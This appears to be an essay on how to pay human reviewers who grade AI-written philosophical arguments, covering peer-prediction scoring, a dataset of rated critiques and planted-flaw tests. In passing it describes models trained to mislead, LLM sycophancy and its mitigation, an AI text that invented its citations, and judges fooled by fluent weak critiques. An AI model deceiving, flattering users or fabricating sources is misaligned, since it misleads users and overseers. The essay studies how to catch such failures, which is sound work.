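These results are weak evidence of how people would behave. Most of the deceptive models were following instructions to mislead, though the method also worked on one that had learned to mislead from ordinary training on human feedback. Someone paying for reviews worries more about reviewers who skip the reading to save effort, and a language model has no such motive.

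### Training a model not to flatter

Language models often change a correct answer to suit the user, which researchers call *sycophancy*. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses the Bayesian truth serum to train a model not to do this, without giving it the correct answers.

The researchers asked a small model the same true-or-false question 64 times, along with a user's opinion. Each response had to include an answer and a prediction of the percentage of people who would say "true". The researchers calculated truth serum scores within the group of 64 and adjusted the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Suppose the user says "true", the answer is "false" in 40 of the responses, and the prediction is 50% in all 64. "False" is then more common than predicted and has an information score of +0.22, while "true" has −0.29.

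They prove that in a large group whose predictions are accurate, an answer that merely follows the user has a lower expected score than an honest one. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user expressed an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy when the user did so rose from 80% to 93%. With training on the correct answers, 5% of answers changed. With an older method that also uses correct answers, 1% changed, and the method used about an eightieth of the computation.

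The theorem may not explain this success. When the researchers rewarded only the predictions, sycophancy fell nearly as much, although that part of the score doesn't depend on the answer given. When they rewarded only the information score, the model ended up giving the same answer to every question. The full serum had little effect on three of the five models they tried on these questions. The peer truth serum worked about as well as the original on the first model, but the robust version for small groups did not significantly reduce sycophancy, despite its stronger guarantee. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the effect comes from rewarding rarer answers more.

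This setting was close to ideal for the serum. Samples from one model in response to one prompt automatically share a prior, while human reviewers do not. Training also changed the model's behaviour directly, so the model didn't need to understand or trust the scoring rule.

The serum rewards the model's own belief, whether or not it is true. When no user's opinion was given, accuracy was 2 points lower after training, so the model had become steadier but no better informed. Suppose 60 of 64 responses miss the flaw in a philosophical argument, and all 64 predict that 90% will call it sound. "Sound" then has an information score of +0.04 and "flawed" has −0.47, so training will make the model less likely to give the correct answer.

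## Paying reviewers who grade AI-written philosophical arguments

AI companies hope that AI systems will do much of the research on making AI safe. Some of that research consists of arguments that neither experiments nor proofs can settle, such as those about which dangers to expect and which overall strategy to follow. Carlsmith argues that developers need to grade such work well enough to get good research from systems capable of it. Bowkis and colleagues warn that if the people checking the work keep missing the same errors, they could approve a convincing but wrong safety assessment, even if the AI systems weren't trying to mislead anyone.

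Arguments are harder to grade when they are well written. In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025), philosophers rated anonymous answers to philosophical questions once a year. By the end of the study, they rated the AI system's answers above those of human experts, even for depth and originality. But a deep and original argument can still be unsound.

The case for paying these graders by peer scoring depends on five premises.

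1. Careful reviewers of the same argument tend to reach similar conclusions.
2. They agree because of the argument's quality, not because of its style or the school of thought it belongs to.
3. The arguments in a batch are similar enough to score together.
4. Reviewers work independently.
5. Reviewers make mistakes mainly through lack of effort, not lack of ability.

There seems to be no experiment that paid people this way for judging philosophical arguments, so the evidence for each premise is indirect.

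### A dataset of rated arguments

The best evidence comes from LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset that Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) describe in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. Each entry has a short text defending a position, a critique of it, and at least one expert's ratings of the critique. The topics include ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Language models wrote about half of the 951 critiques in the first version.

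The researchers collect ratings of critiques because nobody can say whether, for example, utilitarianism is true. They think it is easier to judge whether a particular objection damages a particular defence of it. Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
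| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a reader who makes an effort can tell what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one objection |
| Overall | How good it is, starting from strength × centrality |

If the product of strength and centrality is 0.25, someone who was fully convinced of the position should become about a quarter less confident in it. Raters often can't tell whether a critique refutes a minor claim or fails to refute a major one, so the researchers compare only the product.

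One position in the dataset is meant to derive an "ought" from an "is". Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and its second is that all of her beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what she believes. Another critique is that the second premise is implicitly a moral claim, since it implies that we ought to do whatever she thinks we ought to do. The same raters gave this one 0.95, 1 and 1.

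Rating a pair of short texts takes about 5 to 15 minutes. If we assume 10 minutes and an expert who charges $120 an hour, a reading costs $20, as in the running example.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings by August 2026. Emery Cooper had rated all but 16 of the critiques, and most critiques had only one or two ratings.

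### How far careful reviewers agree

To find out how much the experts disagree, Cooper and colleagues had four people rate the same 52 critiques of 19 positions. Two others rated 43 and 23 of them. The raters couldn't see one another's scores at first. They then discussed their ratings in two meetings totaling 7 to 8 hours, and also in writing. They could change a rating if they found a good reason to, but not merely because others disagreed.

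| | Average distance from the group's final ratings |
|---|---|
| Individual raters before discussion | 0.08 to 0.13 |
| Individual raters after discussion | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| GPT-5 | 0.17 |

These distances are on a scale from 0 to 1 and combine all seven dimensions, with half the weight on the overall score. The raters were therefore fairly close to one another's final views before they talked. Each person's final ratings count towards the group average, which makes the human figures look slightly better.

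Most of the large initial disagreements arose because raters read the position or the critique differently, or disagreed about how much detail a refutation needs. Some raters had misjudged how much of a critique was correct because they only estimated it by eye. Discussion reduced nearly all the large disagreements to 0.3 or less between any two raters, but three remained.

- In one, the raters continued to find each other's interpretations implausible.
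- Another concerned a position that only active interference can make someone unfree, so poverty can't. The critique compares a person born without legs with one whose government removed them at birth, and says it would be odd to call only the first free to walk. Raters disagreed about how compelling this is, and gave overall scores from 0.35 to 0.78.
- The last concerned a proposal to make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique says that people have a right to choose where they live. Raters disagreed about whether the proposal had already taken that into account, and gave scores from 0.13 to 0.70.

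The August 2026 figures allow a rough comparison with the running example. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, explains that a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that a perfect judge would score only about 85, because the experts' ratings contain errors. If two experts err independently, their ratings should correlate at about 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72. In the running example, the correlation between two careful readers is only 0.18.

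This inferred estimate is probably too optimistic for most payers. Many of the critiques in LMCA are plainly bad, with an average overall score of just over 0.3, and bad critiques are easy to agree on. Arguments from a single strong model would vary less in quality. Four of the six raters also wrote the paper that presents the rubric, so strangers would probably agree less, at least until the payer had trained them.

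### Soundness, style and school

Reviewers who agree may just share a philosophical outlook. It is somewhat reassuring that raters in LMCA largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views about its conclusion. But the dispute about freedom shows that intuitions affect ratings, and intuitions often go together with a school of thought. Cooper and colleagues found that differences in intuition caused much less disagreement than differences in interpretation, but they acknowledge that other raters might have given a different result.

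Style is harder to rule out. In LMCA, model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, and the researchers' long critiques are almost always strong. The researchers hid the source of each critique from the raters, but it is often obvious when a language model wrote one. A reviewer could therefore get many ratings roughly right by guessing who wrote each critique.

Readers in other studies could recognise AI writing too. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked 129 people to score the logic of two texts on the same topic, one by an AI and one by a person. At least nine in ten could tell which was which. People who had received no instruction in logic gave the AI text 3.56 on average and the human text 4.20. Those who had received instruction gave them 3.46 and 3.78, and their reasons had more to do with the arguments. Some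 who preferred the AI text praised the research it cited, which the AI had made up.

Cun and colleagues conclude that people's opinions of AI affect how they score its reasoning. That may be right, but with only one pair of texts, it is hard to tell prejudice against AI from a fair judgment that this AI-written text was worse.

AI judges can be fooled in the opposite direction. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes training a medium-sized language model to predict the LMCA ratings. The researchers looked at critiques that the experts had rated 0.1 or below.

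| Weak critiques | Number | Untrained judge's average score | Scored 0.9 or more before training | Scored 0.9 or more after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by a person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained judge may have rewarded fluency or confidence rather than quality. But AI judges had helped choose which model-written critiques to include in LMCA, so these critiques may have been unusually good at fooling such judges. The trained judge kept its advantage on reworded critiques, so it had not merely memorised particular phrases, but it could still have been relying on some superficial feature that survives rewording.

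A payer could test human reviewers in the same way, by having a model reword each argument without changing its content and giving different versions to different reviewers. If ratings of the two versions differ, the reviewers are responding to style. He could also keep the style and change the content. The two Aunt Dahlia critiques are an example. Both are short and confident and begin in almost the same words, but only one is right. Claude Opus 4, an AI model from 2025, gave the incorrect one 0.9.

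Paying for agreement could make the problem of style worse, since people usually find it easier to agree on form. *ArguAgent* (2026) reports that coders graded students' arguments by their structure, for example whether they cited evidence and dealt with counterarguments. The coders gave the same grade 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 91% of the time. Reviewers who used such a checklist would agree well, but they could give a high grade to a structurally complete argument with a false premise.

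### What belongs in one batch

Multi-task scoring compares agreement on one argument with agreement on unrelated ones, so the arguments must look alike before anyone reads them. A random selection from LMCA wouldn't qualify, because its positions come from books, blogs, coursework, competitive debates and language models. Two reviewers who rated critiques by their apparent source would agree much more often than chance.

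If one model wrote all the arguments from similar prompts, reviewers can't profit from recognising AI writing, because every argument is AI-written. They could still base their grades on length, topic or how radical the conclusion is. The payer should therefore compare arguments of similar length on similar topics, and avoid mixing arguments from models that differ in quality.

If two reviewers both misread an ambiguous position, they may agree on every argument about it for the wrong reason. The payer should use arguments about other positions as the unrelated baseline, and should not count ten arguments about one position as ten independent tests of a reviewer.

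It may be better to have reviewers rank the arguments about one position and score each reviewer's ranking against the others'. In the 52-critique test, the experts seldom disagreed with the final ranking of two critiques of the same position unless the critiques were close in quality. But there were so few pairs that Cooper and colleagues advise caution about this result.

### Independent reports and useful discussion

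Peer scoring requires reviewers to report before they hear from one another, but discussion improved the LMCA ratings. People noticed interpretations they had overlooked and corrected careless estimates. Paying reviewers for agreement after discussion encourages them to settle on any common answer, and scoring their first reports against the final consensus encourages them to argue for whatever they said first.

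The payer can avoid both problems by collecting sealed reports, calculating the payments from those alone, and then paying a flat hourly rate for discussion. The discussion can change the verdict on an argument without changing the payments for the reports. But this protects only the current batch, because reviewers who talk regularly will learn one another's tastes and may start to predict their colleagues instead of judging the arguments.

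Discussion is also expensive. If four people attended the LMCA meetings throughout, they spent a combined 30 hours or so on 52 critiques, or about 35 minutes per critique. Their four initial ratings of each critique would have taken about 40 minutes in total. The payer can save money by having reviewers discuss only the arguments they disagree about most, as Cooper and colleagues do for the rest of their dataset.

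Another option is to pass on the objections without bringing the reviewers together. Each reviewer writes down the most serious flaw she found. The payer removes the names and asks fresh reviewers, working separately, whether each objection succeeds. This suits a reviewer who has found a subtle equivocation and expects everyone else to miss it, because the others only have to judge the objection once they see it. The LMCA results suggest that people can judge objections fairly consistently, but nobody has tested the whole procedure. If the payer also rewarded reviewers whose objections succeeded, they would have an incentive to write persuasive objections, whether or not those objections were right.

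Reviewers disagreed most often because they interpreted the arguments differently. The payer could prevent many disagreements by stating each argument's intended conclusion, defining ambiguous terms and saying what background knowledge to assume before reviewers start reading. Reviewers would then be answering the same question, without being told what grade to give.

AI assistants increasingly threaten the independence of reviewers' judgments. In August 2026, the best model scored 73.6 on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, an average in which LMCA counts for 60%. Cooper and colleagues put the highest achievable score at about 91, and they loosely expect LMCA scores to approach their ceiling about a year later. By then, a reviewer who copied the best assistant might match the experts' ratings as well as another expert would.

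### Effort or ability

Rechecking helps even motivated experts. Cooper rechecked most of her ratings of the 52 critiques before the discussion, and her average distance from the group's final ratings fell from 0.12 to 0.08. That was most of the way to where the raters ended up after 7 to 8 hours of meetings. She could see the best AI judges' ratings while rechecking, but felt that they helped little compared with the rechecking.

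So more effort can improve ratings of philosophical arguments. But this result comes from one person, and part of the improvement could be because her own ratings count toward the group average. She also did the extra work without being paid for agreement. A payer could request the same extra work without peer scoring, by paying for 15 minutes per argument instead of 10 and asking for a second look.

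In the running example, extra care is worth more than extra reviewers. When three careful readers vote on a flawed argument, the majority misses the flaw 43% of the time. Adding two more readers raises the cost by two-thirds and lowers this only to 41%. If a second look reduced the share of readers fooled from 45% to 38%, the majority of three would miss the flaw 32% of the time. The 38% is an assumption, since LMCA measures agreement between experts and can't show how many flaws they all missed.

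Some errors will remain however hard people try. The experts had plenty of time to resolve their last three disputes and couldn't. The premise about effort is therefore partly true. Payment could reduce careless mistakes, which are easy to find in the LMCA results. But paying people to agree with each other won't correct the mistakes that careful people share, so a payer needs another method to detect those.

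### Planting flaws

One such method is to plant flaws in the arguments. Carlsmith suggests writing subtly bad philosophical arguments, finding people who can't spot the flaws, and testing whether AI assistance helps them. The same arguments could be used to test human reviewers and set their pay.

Good flaws are difficult to plant, as researchers have found with scientific papers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes 100 errors inserted into ten psychology papers. AI models found the first set too easily, and the errors improved only when the researchers also deleted text, so that a reader had to notice what was missing. In *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026), a program first added sentences that practically named the flaw, and the detector found all of them. The researchers then removed evidence from the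 papers or rewrote whole sections. They point out that removing the support for an assumption doesn't make the assumption false.

The payer could plant an error in an argument about personal identity by making "same person" mean "exactly similar" in one premise and "one and the same" in the next. He could also delete the sentence that restricts a claim to certain cases, then have the conclusion apply to all cases. Planting errors in the reasoning is safest, because a logician can confirm that the conclusion no longer follows, while a planted false premise would often be as debatable as the real ones.

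Language models can produce such material in bulk. *FLAWS* (2025) reports that two models generated more than 13,000 errors aimed at the main claims of 623 papers. Checking the errors is the slow part. In *Tampered ML* (2026), checkers saw the original and the altered design of an experiment side by side and chose the sounder one. They learned what the flaw was only after choosing, and then judged whether it was valid, ambiguous or invalid. A payer could use this procedure for arguments and discard any flaw that fails either test.

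Planting flaws would still give him only half an answer key, because he would know that the altered argument is bad but not that the original is good. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) started from papers that reputable venues had accepted, to make sure that the original reasoning was sound. Philosophers publish arguments that their colleagues reject, so publication would be a poor guarantee of soundness.

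The solution is to give each reviewer one of the two versions at random and ask what is wrong with it. She gains a point for identifying the planted flaw in the altered version and loses one for claiming the original has the same flaw. If she reports a real flaw that the payer didn't know about, her score doesn't change.

Planted flaws probably differ from real ones, as *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* acknowledges. A reviewer who misses obvious planted equivocations is unlikely to do well on real arguments, but one who catches them all may still miss the errors that AI systems make. To catch reviewers who copy an AI assistant, the payer should also test each planted flaw on several AI models and keep some that all of them miss. One model isn't enough, because *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* reports that different models catch surprisingly different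 errors.

### The truth serum and philosophical opinions

Schoenegger has proposed that experimental philosophers use the Bayesian truth serum. These philosophers often survey people online, who earn the same whatever they answer and so do best by finishing quickly. Researchers can't reward correct answers when philosophers disagree about what is correct, but the serum doesn't require a known correct answer.

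In the original trial, the bonus for the highest-scoring third raised the cost by about 45%. People in the serum group took about 14 minutes and those in the control group about 8, mostly because the serum group had to make predictions. Schoenegger acknowledged that the trial tested the instructions more than the scoring rule. Schoenegger and Verheyen later found no significant difference between the serum and a flat fee.

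Grading arguments also differs from answering an experimental philosopher's survey. The philosopher wants to know what people think about torture or free will, so honest answers are enough. Someone who pays for a grade wants to know whether the argument works, and an honest reviewer may be wrong about that. On the other hand, reviewers can find more by reading an argument carefully than by reading a one-line statement carefully, so an incentive has more room to improve their answers.

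The serum makes most sense when a payer has a single hard argument to grade, because multi-task scoring needs several similar ones. The question should be specific, such as "Does this objection refute the second premise?" rather than "Is this argument sound?", so that all the reviewers consider the same possible flaw. They should also be able to answer that the objection works for a reason most people will miss.

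### Four ways to pay for a batch

Suppose a payer has 100 short AI-written arguments and wants three experts to read each one. At 10 minutes per reading, that is 50 hours of work, or $6,000 at $120 an hour. The table compares four designs. No experiment has compared them, so the costs are estimates based on the running example and the LMCA reading times.

| Design | Expert hours | Approximate cost | What has to go right |
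|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | 50 | $6,000 | Reviewers care about the work |
| Planted flaws | 80 | $9,600 | Planted flaws resemble real ones |
| Multi-task scoring of rubric items | 50 | $6,000 | Peers read independently and don't go by style |
| Flat pay, then truth serum questions on the ten hardest arguments | 88 | $10,500 | Reviewers can predict one another and believe that honesty pays |

Flat pay gives reviewers no financial reason to read carefully, but also none to hide an unusual objection. The LMCA experts produced consistent ratings without any bonus for agreement. With a required five-minute second look, this design would cost $9,000, still less than using planted flaws.

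In the planted-flaw design, each reviewer reads 20 extra arguments, half altered. That adds 10 hours, and making and checking the arguments might take another 20 hours. The payer can reuse them until reviewers start to recognise them. If he relies on these 20 verdicts to make all 120 readings worthwhile, each verdict must change a reviewer's pay by about $600. Few reviewers would accept such stakes, so he would more likely pay mostly flat fees with a modest bonus.

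Multi-task scoring seems to cost no more than flat pay because it requires no extra readings. The payer should score reviewers only on rubric items that require judgment. In the examples that Cooper and colleagues print, nearly every rater gives full marks for clarity and zero for dead weight, so agreement on those items is little evidence of careful reading. Honest experts divide credit differently between strength and centrality, so the payer should score the product of the two instead of each separately, and perhaps also score correctness. The experts found scores near 0 or 1 much easier to justify than scores between 0.2 and 0.8, so three grades such as "fails", "does some damage" and "refutes" may be precise enough.

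This design's cost is also the hardest to predict. At $250 per point, a careful reviewer earns about $2,000 for the 100 arguments, with a standard deviation of about $900. But if all three reviewers judged the arguments by length, and half were long, each would earn about $12,500. The payer needs to cap earnings and plant a few flaws in the arguments to detect whether reviewers have stopped reading.

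In the truth serum design, the payer first buys ordinary flat-rate readings to see where reviewers disagree. He then recruits 15 new people for each of the ten most disputed arguments and allows them 15 minutes each, including time for predictions, which costs $450 per argument. If he promised that nobody would lose money at the full rate from the running example, he would have to pay about $2,100 per argument. A small bonus for high scores would be more realistic but would give a weaker incentive. The design also gives him enough answers and predictions to apply the surprisingly popular rule.

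On present evidence, flat pay with a second look and a few planted flaws seems the best starting point. It depends on the fewest assumptions, and the payer can use the planted flaws to check whether reviewers catch errors, which agreement between reviewers can't show. Multi-task scoring would be worth adding only if it led reviewers to catch more flaws for the same money.

The payer can also train a model on the flat-rate ratings. Each training run for the AI judge used about 340 rated critiques, which an expert would need about 57 hours to rate. The training closed around half the gap between the judge and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model. On one split of the data, longer training on only 262 critiques lowered the error further, to less than half its original level. The judge would learn any mistakes the experts share, but a payer with thousands of arguments to grade may get more from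 it than from any bonus scheme.

### A pilot

An experiment on multi-task scoring should measure whether reviewers catch planted flaws without objecting more often to the original arguments. It shouldn't use agreement between reviewers as its measure of success, because the scheme pays for agreement, so agreement may rise even if the reviews get worse.

The payer could prepare two versions of each of 36 arguments and recruit 180 reviewers trained in philosophy. He could then randomly assign the reviewers to three groups with the same average pay.

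- The first group receives a flat fee.
- The second receives a flat fee and must take a second look, within the same total time.
- The third earns its money through multi-task scoring against peers who saw the same versions.

Each reviewer sees 18 original and 18 altered arguments and never learns which are which. No one's pay depends on the planted flaws, so they remain a fair test of all three schemes. The reviewers work in three sessions and see their earnings after each, because people in earlier experiments learned from what they were paid. All groups read the same request for careful work, so that the payer can separate the effect of the payments from the effect of being told that honesty pays.

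Each person would spend about 6 hours, for a total of 1,080 hours. That would cost about $130,000 with experts, or $43,000 with doctoral students at $40 an hour, plus the cost of making the flaws. The main result for each reviewer is the share of originals she calls sound minus the share of altered arguments she calls sound. In the running example, this is 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.40. If reviewers' true abilities vary with a standard deviation of 0.15, which is a guess, the pilot has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.11 in one group over another.

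If the multi-task group scores 0.52 and the other two score 0.40, the payer has good evidence that the payments work, at least for planted flaws. If all three groups score the same, he can rule out a gain of more than about 0.07 from peer scoring. A smaller gain could still be worthwhile over thousands of arguments, so he should decide beforehand how large a gain would justify the extra trouble.

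He should also check whether the multi-task group agrees more from one session to the next without catching more flaws. If so, its members are probably learning to agree on something other than the quality of the arguments. To find out whether it is style, he can include reworded copies of some originals and see whether that group judges them differently from the originals. If it does, and the difference grows over the sessions, he should stop paying for agreement even if the reviewers' verdicts still look reasonable.
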